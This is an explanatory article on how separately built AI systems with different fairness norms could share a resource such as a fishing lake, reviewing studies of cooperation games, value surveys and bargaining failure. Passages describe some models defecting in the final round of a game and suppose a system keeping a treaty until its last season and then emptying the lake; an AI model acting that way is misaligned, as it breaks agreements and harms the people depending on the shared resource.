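# Interoperability between differently aligned AI systems managing a shared commons

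## Shared resources, norms and what "differently aligned" means

Interoperability between differently aligned AI systems is the problem of getting systems that follow different rules to work together. It arises when governments or companies hand decisions to systems they built or bought separately, and those systems draw on the same resource, such as the fish in a border lake, the water of a river, a band of radio spectrum or the capacity of a network. Engineers have long experience of making separately built machines exchange data, but much less of machines that exchange data and still follow different rules about what a fair share is, what counts as cheating and who should give way.

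Economists call a resource of this kind a commons, or common-pool resource. It is hard to keep people from using it, and what one user takes is no longer available to the others. It is also hard to keep people from using a public good, such as a weather forecast, but one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. The difficulty with a public good is getting people to pay for it, whereas the difficulty with a commons is preventing overuse.

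Commons also differ in how long damage lasts. A radio channel made unusable by crowding recovers fully once its users stop transmitting, whereas an overfished lake starts the next season with fewer fish.

### A lake with a limit of 50

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on a simulated lake with five fishermen. Suppose instead that two regions share the lake, and each has put an AI system in charge of its fleet. The lake holds at most 100 units of fish, and whatever is left after each season doubles, up to that limit. If the lake starts full, the two fleets together can take at most 50 units every season indefinitely, because the 50 they leave will double back to 100.

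More generally, if a season opens with a stock of *h* and the fleets take *x*, the next season opens with 2(*h* − *x*), up to a maximum of 100. The stock does not shrink as long as *x* is at most half of *h*. The limit is therefore 50 when the lake is full, but only 40 when the stock is 80. If the fleets want the lake to refill from 80 by next season, they can take at most 30.

The effects of slight overfishing grow quickly. If the fleets take 51 fish every season instead of 50, the following seasons open with 98, then 94, 86, 70 and 38, and in the sixth season there are not enough fish for the usual catch. For the first few years, the fleets could easily blame the decline on bad weather. Taking too little is also wasteful, though less harmful. If the fleets take only 40 from a full lake, the remaining 60 would double to 120, but the lake has room for only 100, so leaving the extra ten fish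 uncaught does not increase the next season's stock.

At one point Piatti and colleagues describe their scenarios as a type of public goods game. Restraint is a public good in the fishing scenario, since every fleet gains from the fish that one fleet leaves behind, but the fish themselves are not, because only one fleet can catch any given fish.

### Norms, principals and agreements

An AI system's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. At the lake, the principals are the two regions, and the systems are their agents. Each system may serve its own region faithfully, but that is not enough to keep the lake alive. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the general point that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Most alignment work concerns a single system and the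 people it serves, so it leaves this problem largely unaddressed.

A norm is a rule about acceptable conduct in a group, together with the response to a breach. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a norm as having three parts: the courses of action that comply, a test for whether someone has deviated, and a punishment for deviating. At the lake, a norm might limit the catch to 25 a season, count a reported catch above 25 as a breach, and punish a breach by taking an extra five next time.

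Splitting the norm up like this is useful because two norms can match in one part and differ in another. Both regions may accept 25 as the proper catch, but one may check it each season while the other checks the average over three seasons. A catch of 30 after a catch of 20 would then breach the first region's norm but not necessarily the second's.

Defection means breaking a cooperative arrangement for one's own gain. If the regions have settled on 25 each and one system takes 35 because the price of fish is high, it has defected. If it takes 35 because its rule assigns catches by population and it never accepted an equal split, it has not defected. The lake loses the same number of fish in both cases, so an observer who sees only the catch cannot tell them apart.

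An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Over the long run, every steady split of the full 50 meets that test, including 25 and 25, 30 and 20, and even 50 and nothing. A split of 20 and 20 fails because both fleets could take more. A split of 30 and 30 also fails, because by the third season only 40 fish are left for fleets that expect 60. Hammond and colleagues call any outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal a "conflict" when interests partly overlap and partly clash, so by their definition an emptied lake is a conflict even if nobody meant any harm.

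Pareto-optimality rules out waste but does not address fairness, so the regions must still choose among many Pareto-optimal agreements that they rank differently. This is a bargaining problem, and the disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Suppose that without an agreement the fleets race each other and land everything in one season, 50 each. If they instead agree to land 25 each per season, each fleet's total catch matches that after two seasons and exceeds it from the third.

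The disagreement point may favor one region. If one region has faster boats and would win the race by 80 to 20, the slower region is better off under the agreement from the first season, but the faster region only from the fourth. The faster region is in a better position to hold out for more, and its AI system presumably will if it serves its principal well.

### Where the differences come from

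AI systems are differently aligned when their training or their instructions lead them to act on different norms or values. Such a difference can arise in at least four places.

National rules and culture are the most obvious source of differences in alignment. One region's fishing law may favour whoever has fished the lake longest, while the other's may favour the poorest villages, and each region will want a system that obeys its own law. Training is another source, because developers choose the data, the examples of good conduct and the goals from which a system learns, and two companies under the same national law can choose differently. The language of use may matter too, since the same model may give different answers when asked for a fair division in two languages. Users' instructions can also change the norm a system acts on without changing the model, as when a fleet manager tells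 it to put profit first.

Most experiments vary the model, the language of the prompt or the instructions, because a researcher can change these in an afternoon but can't randomly assign a country's laws and habits. Piatti and colleagues, for example, ran their scenarios with fifteen different models. In a separate test, they added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of the others.

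Experimenters who study national rules tend to introduce them through training or instructions. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When put on the same simulated road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Copies without this training failed in only 2 of 40, probably because both fell back on the same habit.

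Forty runs with an old model cannot show how often current systems would fail, and another model, GPT-4, had written the training examples to fit the two conventions. The comparison is still useful because each specialised model had learned a rule that keeps traffic safe wherever everyone follows it, yet training it for one country's roads made it worse at sharing a road with the other model. Better driving skill would not have helped much. Announcing their conventions beforehand might have, but an ambulance approaching from behind leaves little time for that.

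### Messages, meanings and conduct

ISO/IEC's *Internet of Things (IoT)* (2019) defines interoperability as the ability of systems to exchange information and use it. This definition covers several different achievements, and for the lake it helps to distinguish three layers: messages that the other side can parse, terms that mean the same on both sides, and compatible rules of conduct.

Suppose one system reports a catch of 30 for the spring season. At the lowest layer, the other system has to receive the report and find the number in it, which depends on connections and file formats.

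The next layer concerns what the number refers to. One system may count fish that the crew threw back dead as "catch" while another does not, and "spring" may end on different days in the two regions. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with an order to book a flight to Springfield. The agent can parse the order, but there are Springfields in both Illinois and Massachusetts, and a human travel agent would ask which one the customer meant.

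Suppose all of this works, and both systems know that the fleet landed 30 units, dead fish included, between the same two dates. Under one region's norm, the catch is a breach and calls for retaliation, while under the other's it uses up what was left of last year's allowance. More precise definitions will not help, because the two systems already agree on every fact in the report. They disagree about what should follow from those facts, and that disagreement belongs to the third layer.

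The interoperability framework that Yuan and colleagues use stops at shared meaning, but several others include further layers. ISO/IEC lists behavioural interoperability, where the result matches what the parties expected, and policy interoperability, where the exchange complies with the laws and policies that apply to each party. The European Commission's *Interoperability layers*, written for cross-border public services, has a legal layer for organisations that work under different laws and an organisational layer for aligning their processes and expectations. In *Interoperability*, Berg (2024) includes coordination around values and goals in the organisational layer, and distinguishes being able to receive data from being able to interpret it or act on it.

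ISO/IEC also warns that meaning, behaviour and policy can be a much bigger challenge than moving the data. It had in mind sensors and household devices, whose makers fix most of their behaviour in advance. An AI agent that decides for itself how to respond to a neighbour's catch can be far less predictable. Current protocols for exchanges between AI agents give little help with these issues. Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined five of them in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* and found that none had a built-in way to vote or record dissent.

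### Three failures

When the systems' rules of conduct are incompatible, the result can be a conflict of norms, a misprediction or a bargaining breakdown. All three may well occur in one bad season, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

A conflict of norms is narrower than conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it. It occurs when each system follows its own rule correctly but the resulting actions are incompatible. The two cars in front of the ambulance are a pure case because both models had the same goal. At the lake, suppose one region's fleet leaves part of its quota uncaught after a poor year so that the stock can recover, but the other region's rule gives unused quota to whoever can fish it. The second fleet then catches the fish that the first one spared, and the stock gets no relief from fishing.

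Misprediction happens when one system expects the other to behave as it would. Suppose that the two regions have agreed on 25 fish each per season, and a hard winter cuts the stock to 80. System A treats the agreed figure as a ceiling and wants the lake full again by next season, which means a total catch of 30. It takes 15 and expects system B to do the same. B treats the figure as a fixed entitlement and takes 25. The 40 fish that remain double to 80, so the stock is no larger than it was before the catch.

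If A wrongly concludes that B has defected and goes back to 25 itself, the two fleets take 50 from a stock of 80. The next season opens with 60 and the one after that with 20, although neither fleet has ever taken more than the agreed 25, which would have been sustainable indefinitely in a full lake. Stastny and colleagues saw trained agents make a similar mistake in a simple computer game, where they punished a partner for moves that served a different but impartial idea of a good outcome.

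Bargaining can break down without any misunderstanding. Both systems know the lake's limit and which principle of fairness the other applies. But their claims add up to more than 50, and neither accepts the other's principle as a reason to claim less, so they end up at the disagreement point, although many divisions would have left both regions better off. After the hard winter, A could have raised the matter before the season opened if it had known that B fished to a fixed quota. In this case, both systems already have that kind of knowledge and still disagree.

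## How far AI systems differ in the norms they act on

How often two systems managing a shared lake would clash, mispredict each other or fail to agree depends on how far apart their norms are. Researchers mainly measure this in two ways. They have models play games in which a player must give something up to cooperate, and they give models the questionnaires that sociologists use to compare nations. The games show wide differences, even between models from the same company. The questionnaires show smaller differences, and the measurements are less reliable than the published numbers suggest.

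### How a difference gets into a model

A language model starts by learning to predict text, most of it from the web, and web text differs by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large public collections of training text for state media (news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences). State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, which have far more other text. Some of these outlets are editorially independent, including all those that supplied the 7.7% share in Norwegian Nynorsk.

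Models pick up some of the slant of state-controlled media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. They also compared many countries and found more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this result is only a correlation. Both patterns vary with the language of the prompt, whoever built the model. An American model trained on the same Uyghur pages as a Chinese one should have much the same slant in Uyghur, so shared web text probably makes models from different countries more alike.

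Developers can also leave text out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out Russian-language pages on topics such as LGBT rights, on which Russian law suppresses all views but one.

Preference training gives a developer more influence over the norms a model acts on. People, or another model, rate sample answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that rate well, so the company's idea of good conduct enters through the ratings. But companies borrow from each other here too. A standard approach is to train for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, and a developer that trains on the output of a rival's model may also pick up the rival's values. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Made-in China, Thinking in America*).

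National law is the most direct way to give AI systems different norms, at least on paper. Haslett and colleagues cite a 2023 directive from the Cyberspace Administration of China that AI systems should align with "socialist core values". Such a rule plainly affects what a chatbot may say about politics, but its implications for a fishing quota are much less clear. Some developers try to reflect a region's values without any legal duty to do so. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) report that the German project OpenGPT-X designed its model Teuken to reflect European values better than English-centred models do.

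### Cooperation in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how AI systems act. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games from experimental economics, producing 826,990 decisions across 51,906 trials. Each prompt gave the rules in words, the moves so far and a request for the next move. The options were labelled with neutral letters so that a model could not choose one because of a word like "cooperate".

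The models behaved much alike in many of the games. When two players had to match each other's choices, all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was only 0.06. It was 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games such as guessing two-thirds of the average guess. Affonso suggests that the models learned this behavior from the logic and mathematics in their shared training text.

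However, the models differed widely in how often they cooperated. Affonso measured this in ten games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or makes the selfish move, which is called defecting whether or not the players had agreed on anything. In the standard version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once.

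Only one of the ten games looks much like the lake. Players share 100 units, and each takes between 0 and 50. If they take more than 70 in total, the resource collapses and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise each keeps what it took. Affonso describes the best outcome as an equal harvest well below the limit, but under these payoffs a total below 70 wastes units the players could have kept. With two players, every split of exactly 70 is Pareto-optimal, which makes the game closer to a bargaining problem than to a test of restraint. Affonso reports the scores only as part of the ten-game average, so readers cannot tell which models collapsed the resource.

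Cooperation also changed between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% and 15.1% for two GPT-4.1 models, then to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8%. The larger models don't fit either trend well. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and cooperation fell from 56.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It seems safer to conclude that cooperation varies erratically between versions than that OpenAI's models are becoming less cooperative and Google's more so.

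The last round of a game is revealing because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Three of Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated 56% to 59% of the time in round ten, while the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dropped from 61% to 32%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of cases in round nine and in none in round ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round, but its GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5%, much as Gemini 3 Pro did, so these patterns don't divide neatly by company. If the two regions at the lake had a treaty with a fixed end date, a system that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro might keep to it until the final season and then take all it could from the lake.

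Most models responded to their partner's previous move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a cooperative move and 4.5% after a defection, and for Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%. Affonso likens Claude to tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move, and calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" that never forgive. These figures can't support that distinction, because a strict tit-for-tat player would also never cooperate right after a defection. Telling the two apart requires seeing how a model treats a partner that has defected once and gone back to cooperating. At the lake, a true grudge-holder would respond to a single disputed catch by racing to take fish from then on.

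Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, also played each other. Cooperative models cooperated less when their partner defected, and most models cooperated no more with others than with copies of themselves. Each of the nine frontier models played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per combination of game and opponent.

This makes the headline range hard to interpret, because a model that reciprocates will cooperate more when its partners do. In the rounds where the model could react to an earlier move, Claude Opus 4.6's partners had just cooperated 72% of the time, compared with only 50% for partners of Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had kept its own reactions but faced the same mix of moves as Opus, it would have cooperated a little over 50% of the time instead of 40%, closing more than a third of the gap between them. The correction is rough,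 since some of Opus's partners cooperated only because Opus did.

### Survey questions put to models

In the World Values Survey, people in many countries answer questions about religion, migration, morals and other topics. In one set of questions, they rate how justifiable various actions are, such as divorce or claiming government benefits illegally, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers give a model the same questions, ask for only a number, and repeat each question to average out random variation. Then they compare the model's pattern of answers with those of people in each country.

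Haslett and colleagues compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of Chinese and American respondents. They used 19 items from the survey and the 36 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers care, equality, reward by merit, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered each item 20 times per condition, in English and in Chinese. The researchers rescaled the answers so that a general tendency to give high ratings would not affect the comparison. They then treated each set of answers as a vector and measured how closely its direction matched those of the Chinese and American respondents' vectors.

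All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey items, this tilt was slightly weaker in the Chinese models, but the coefficient for that difference was 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the tilt itself. On the moral questionnaire, the initial test found no such difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the tilt only a little.

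On the moral questionnaire, the tilt came from the items on care, meaning the avoidance of harm. On the World Values Survey, it came mostly from the questions on homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and illicit benefits. The items on equality and on reward by merit, which are the closest to a commons dispute over who gets how many fish, did not produce it.

National differences show up more clearly when the subject is politics. Buyl and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, then had each model rate, in a fresh conversation, how favourable its own descriptions were. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes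 the model and the language at once, so it can't separate their effects, and the models date from 2024. Still, one would expect national content rules to affect how models describe named politicians.

Chinese models also differ among themselves. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models' responses with a well-known set of national culture scores. Alibaba's Qwen matched China's scores on every dimension, while DeepSeek was close to the American models on attitudes to hierarchy and scored highest of all the models tested on indulgence. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that the answers of EuroLLM, a European model, depended strongly on whether the prompt's language matched the country, and attributed this to its European training data.

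How much weight can such results bear? Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave ten survey questions to twelve models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) ÷ spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases, the noise was larger than the differences the survey is supposed to detect. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, about as far as some countries are from each other. On the same map, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about 3 units from GPT-4o Mini but less than 1 unit from a Qwen model.

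Refusals also complicate these comparisons. AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, would not answer the question about national pride. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in a neutral answer as an experiment, the model landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often shifted AI models' answers by more than a standard deviation of the differences between countries. The paper also revisited a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. When forced to choose, the model produced a similar ranking, but when "no preference" was an option, it chose that every time.

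A single model's position on a cultural map means very little. The general tilt is better supported, because it appeared in all 20 models Haslett and colleagues tested. Nguyen and Ahmad likewise found that every model they could place, including the French and Chinese ones, fell in the half of the map that stresses self-expression. However, they asked only in English, and they suspect the questionnaire itself contributes to the pattern.

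### From games to work

These differences matter little for a fishery unless a model's answers and game moves carry over to its work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested this directly in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 models with downloadable weights play six games, then had the same models work in teams that shared a budget while analysing data and writing a scientific report.

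One of the games is a commons in which ten players share 100 tokens and each may take up to 10. The game triples whatever remains and divides it equally, so a token left in the pool is worth 3 to the group but only 0.3 to the player who left it. Models came near the best group outcome in 0.5% of cases.

According to the paper's abstract, models that coordinate well and invest in joint production write better reports on all three measures, but the detailed results are more mixed. The table shows how much each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each behaviour.

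| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking more from the commons | −0.065 | +0.651 | no clear effect |
| Taking more from the commons when players can fine each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Drawing more from a joint production budget | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More effort where the weakest player sets the payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |

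Only the third row is consistent in direction. Models that drew heavily on a joint budget in the game also did worse as teams, which is at least relevant evidence for a commons. The first two rows are hard to believe. A change of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 is very large, and the opposite signs for two nearly identical behaviours suggest that the regression could not separate their effects. The regression also uses 3,473 observations but only 41 models, each with a single score per game. Kumar and colleagues claim only an association, not a cause.

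The study came closer to a causal test in some runs, where the researchers prompted the agents to reason about what the others were thinking. This made the agents more cooperative in the games. In the work task, it helped teams finish their reports but made no clear difference to accuracy or quality. A change that improves play in a game may therefore do little to improve performance on the job the game is meant to represent.

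### Developer or nation

The published cooperation rates only partly support Affonso's conclusion that the developer is the strongest predictor of how much a model cooperates. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in their rates, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Among the 16 models that played each other, grouping by developer explains no more of the variance than random grouping would. The clearest developer effect is Anthropic's, whose four frontier models had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%, higher than all five frontier models from OpenAI and Google that faced the same fixed opponents.

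In the same data, a model's country of origin explains almost none of the variation. The three Chinese models averaged 39.0%, the 21 American models 39.5%, and France's Mistral 37.5%. Among the 16 models that played each other, the Chinese average stays at 39% and the American average drops to 28%. But the American models in that group range from 1.5% to 56.8%, and three Chinese models are too few to establish a national pattern.

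The surveys support this, except on political subjects where a government has an obvious interest in the answer. However, they tested general-purpose models, and none tested a system that a government had trained or instructed to apply its own fisheries law. Two neighbouring governments' systems of that kind could differ as much as their laws do.

Without such instructions, each region at the lake would learn little from knowing which country the other's system came from. Knowing the exact model would help more, but only until the next update. If one region had replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, which comes from the same American company, its neighbour would have gone from a partner that cooperated half the time in Affonso's games to one that cooperated 6% of the time.

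## Bargaining breakdown when each side has its own rule of fairness

Suppose the lake is full and the two AI systems agree about every fact, including the catch limit of 50 fish and the rule each uses to divide the catch. System A divides by need. Its region has more poor villages, so its rule gives its own region 30 fish and B's region 20. System B divides by past use. Its fleet has landed three fifths of the catch for decades, so its rule gives B's region 30 and A's 20. Each system sends its boats out for 30, and together they catch 60. The 40 fish left in the lake double to 80, and the next catch of 60 leaves only 20. These double to 40 by the third season, when the fleets expect to catch 60 again and empty the lake.

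Neither system cheated, yet each region has landed only 80 fish in total, assuming they shared the last 40 equally. A region that had given in completely and taken 20 a season would have reached 80 after four seasons, and the lake would still be full. Unless the regions are very impatient, each would have done better by accepting the other's proposal than by insisting on its own.

### Four rules for dividing a gain

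Stastny and colleagues developed a theory of this kind of failure. In their version of a bargaining problem, the competing agreements are all equilibria, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own conduct. Such a problem can therefore be hard even when nobody gains by cheating, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, which is hard because the parties are tempted to cheat.

In a game called Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, and they choose without consulting each other. In the symmetric version, Bach is worth 3 to the first person and 2 to the second, Stravinsky is worth 2 and 3, and both get nothing if they go to different concerts. A game is symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs the players can reach, they can also reach the swapped pair. Symmetric games have a natural solution, which here is to choose the concert by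 a fair coin flip that both people can see. Each then gets 2.5 on average, and no impartial rule, meaning one that ignores who is who, ranks any other outcome higher.

If only the number of fish counts, the lake is also symmetric, because if the regions can get 30 and 20 fish, they can also get 20 and 30. An equal split is then the obvious answer. The lake is no longer symmetric if a fish is worth more to one region, or if one region would do better in a race to catch fish. A region that wants more than half therefore has an incentive to argue that one of these differences applies in its favor.

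In the asymmetric version of the game, Bach gives the two players 4 and 1, Stravinsky gives them 2 each, and a mismatch still gives them nothing. Several well-known rules of fairness now rank these outcomes differently. Economists call such a rule a welfare function, which is a formula that combines the players' payoffs to rank outcomes. In the table, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the payoffs, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the payoffs at the disagreement point (zero here), and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the most each player could get (4 and 2).

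| Rule | What it looks for | Choice in this game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest *V*₁ + *V*₂ | Bach: (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | The largest value of the smaller gain, *V*₁ − *d*₁ or *V*₂ − *d*₂ | Stravinsky: (2, 2) |
| Nash | The largest (*V*₁ − *d*₁) × (*V*₂ − *d*₂) | Fair coin: (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains in the ratio (*M*₁ − *d*₁) : (*M*₂ − *d*₂) | Fair coin: (3, 1.5) |

The payoffs sum to 5 for Bach and 4 for Stravinsky, while the smaller payoff is 1 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky. The Nash product is 4 for both concerts, so it favors neither unless the players can randomize. If they choose Bach with probability *p*, their average payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*. The product is highest at *p* = ½, a fair coin flip, where it is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The coin flip also gives gains in the 2-to-1 ratio required by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

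A utilitarian agent, trained to maximise the sum of the payoffs, will therefore choose Bach, and an egalitarian agent, trained to maximise the smaller payoff, will choose Stravinsky. If they play each other, both get zero. This happens even if each agent's rule favours the other player. If the first player is egalitarian and the second utilitarian, each insists on the outcome that pays it less, Stravinsky for the first and Bach for the second, and they still fail to coordinate.

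Each of the four rules has a good argument for it and a known weakness. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules need a common unit for the two parties' benefits. If we measure the second player's payoffs in units a third as large, Bach gives (4, 3) and Stravinsky (2, 6). Stravinsky now has the higher sum and Bach the higher minimum, so both rules reverse their choices although nothing about the concerts has changed. Two utilitarian systems at the lake could clash merely because they disagreed about how much a fish is worth to a poor village. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do not depend on the units, but under the Nash rule a party can end up worse off because the available payoffs have risen, and under Kalai–Smorodinsky, adding a third option can change which of the first two ranks higher.

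The theory limits which demands can count as fair. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, but the second has a lower total, a wider gap and a lower minimum, so no impartial welfare function would prefer it. A system that insists on the second is being selfish, and its counterpart needn't treat that demand as a rival view of fairness.

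System B's rule fits less well into this scheme because division by past use depends on how much each party fished before, while a welfare function depends only on the payoffs. The paper's general definition of a norm allows such a rule, but its experiments cover only welfare functions. This gap matters because many disputes over a commons concern history.

### Fairness rules among people

If nearly everyone used the same rule of fairness, developers could train it into every system and the problem would be small. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) tested how far people agree by having members of 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum worth a day or two's wages, and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal is a small bargaining breakdown that leaves both players with nothing.

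In industrial societies, the average offer is about 44% of the sum. In the 15 societies, it ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia. Refusal rates also varied. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half of them were 30% or less. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less.

The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as unfairly low ones. In those societies, accepting a large gift makes the receiver subordinate and creates a debt that the giver can call in at any time. An offer of 58%, ordinary among the Lamelara, would have been awkward there. Generosity causes much the same problem for the two players who miss each other at the concert.

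Average offers were higher in societies where people depended more on working together outside the family and where they bought and sold more in markets. These two features explained 68% of the variation in average offers. Age, sex and relative wealth did not predict what individuals offered. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players looked for a familiar situation that the game resembled and then acted as they would in it. The Orma of Kenya, for example, quickly named a related game after their village collections for schools and roads, and contributed generously.

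The samples were small, often 30 to 70 people per society. Players faced others from their own society, so the results show how much the rules differ but not how often strangers with different rules would fail to agree. *How Norms Can Generate Conflict* (Winter, Rauhut and Helbing, 2012) comes closer to answering that question, with a model and an experiment in which deals fail even though the people involved have cooperative motives.

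Much larger samples also show disagreement about fairness beyond remote villages. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Views of fairness differed significantly between countries, and the main division was over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The meritocratic view, which accepts inequality that people have earned, was most common in the West. Egalitarian and libertarian views had substantial support in many countries. In a separate study, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accept significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations.

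System B's claim depends on why its fleet landed three fifths of the catch. A meritocrat may accept the claim if B's crews were better, but an egalitarian won't accept it if the fish happen to spawn near B's shore. The catch records don't show which explanation is right.

### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues ran the experiments most relevant to systems that a government has deliberately trained on its own rule of fairness, though they used small neural networks instead of language models. They compared self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, to cross-play, in which agents meet partners that trained separately. Self-play is the easier test because the agents have had all of training to settle on a shared arrangement. If two governments each buy a system and use it at the lake, the systems will meet under cross-play conditions.

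The experiments used four games. Two had a single cooperative outcome:

- the prisoner's dilemma, played repeatedly
- the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid. Any coin is worth 1 to the player who picks it up, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour, so both do best by leaving the other's coins alone.

The other two were asymmetric bargaining problems:

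- the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, played repeatedly
- a bargaining version of the Coin Game. The players can take a "Cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "Disagreement coin". Always sharing the Cooperation coins gives the highest total, but a rule that also cares about equality lets the worse-off player take a Disagreement coin now and then.

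The agents learned by one of two algorithms. In the first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent adjusts its behaviour while allowing for how the adjustment will change what its partner learns next. It uses no preset rule of fairness. The second, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, requires such a rule in the form of a chosen welfare function. The agent first trains a pair of cooperative policies that maximise this function, along with a policy for punishment. During play, it compares what its partner gained from each move with what the cooperative move would have brought. If the partner has gained too much by departing from the cooperative policy, the agent punishes it for a while and then returns to cooperation.

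Stastny and colleagues trained the second kind of agent on either the utilitarian rule or an inequity-averse one, which takes the sum of the payoffs and subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. They scored each pairing from 0, for complete disagreement, to 1, for the best possible outcome under at least one of the rules in use. This measure is lenient, since agents can score 1 by agreeing on either rule.

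In the games with a single cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, cross-play lowered payoffs slightly when agents had the same welfare function and usually lowered them a great deal when they had different ones. Leaving fairness out of the training does not necessarily avoid the problem. LOLA agents were trained without a fairness rule, and in the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game some pairs settled on one concert and some on the other, though they all learned by the same method. Agents from pairs that had settled on different concerts then failed to coordinate when they met.

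In the bargaining Coin Game, the score depended heavily on which player held which rule. It was 0.12 when the first player was utilitarian and the second inequity-averse, and 0.92 when the rules were swapped. This is probably because the first player benefits more from the Cooperation coins. An inequity-averse second player takes some Disagreement coins to even out the payoffs, and its utilitarian partner punishes this as if it were defection. A utilitarian second player never takes those coins, so its partner has nothing to punish. Two systems with different rules may therefore work together for years if the worse-off system's rule gives it no reason to object.

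Some experimental choices make the results look cleaner than they were. Some agents trained on the utilitarian rule in Bach or Stravinsky learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome, so those labelled "utilitarian" were only slightly different, and mixing the two kinds caused little extra failure. The evidence for the main finding comes from the other three combinations of bargaining game and algorithm. The tit-for-tat agents also had exact information about their partner's payoffs, which no fishing region could expect to have. They would presumably have done worse with less information.

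### Agents that accept more than one rule

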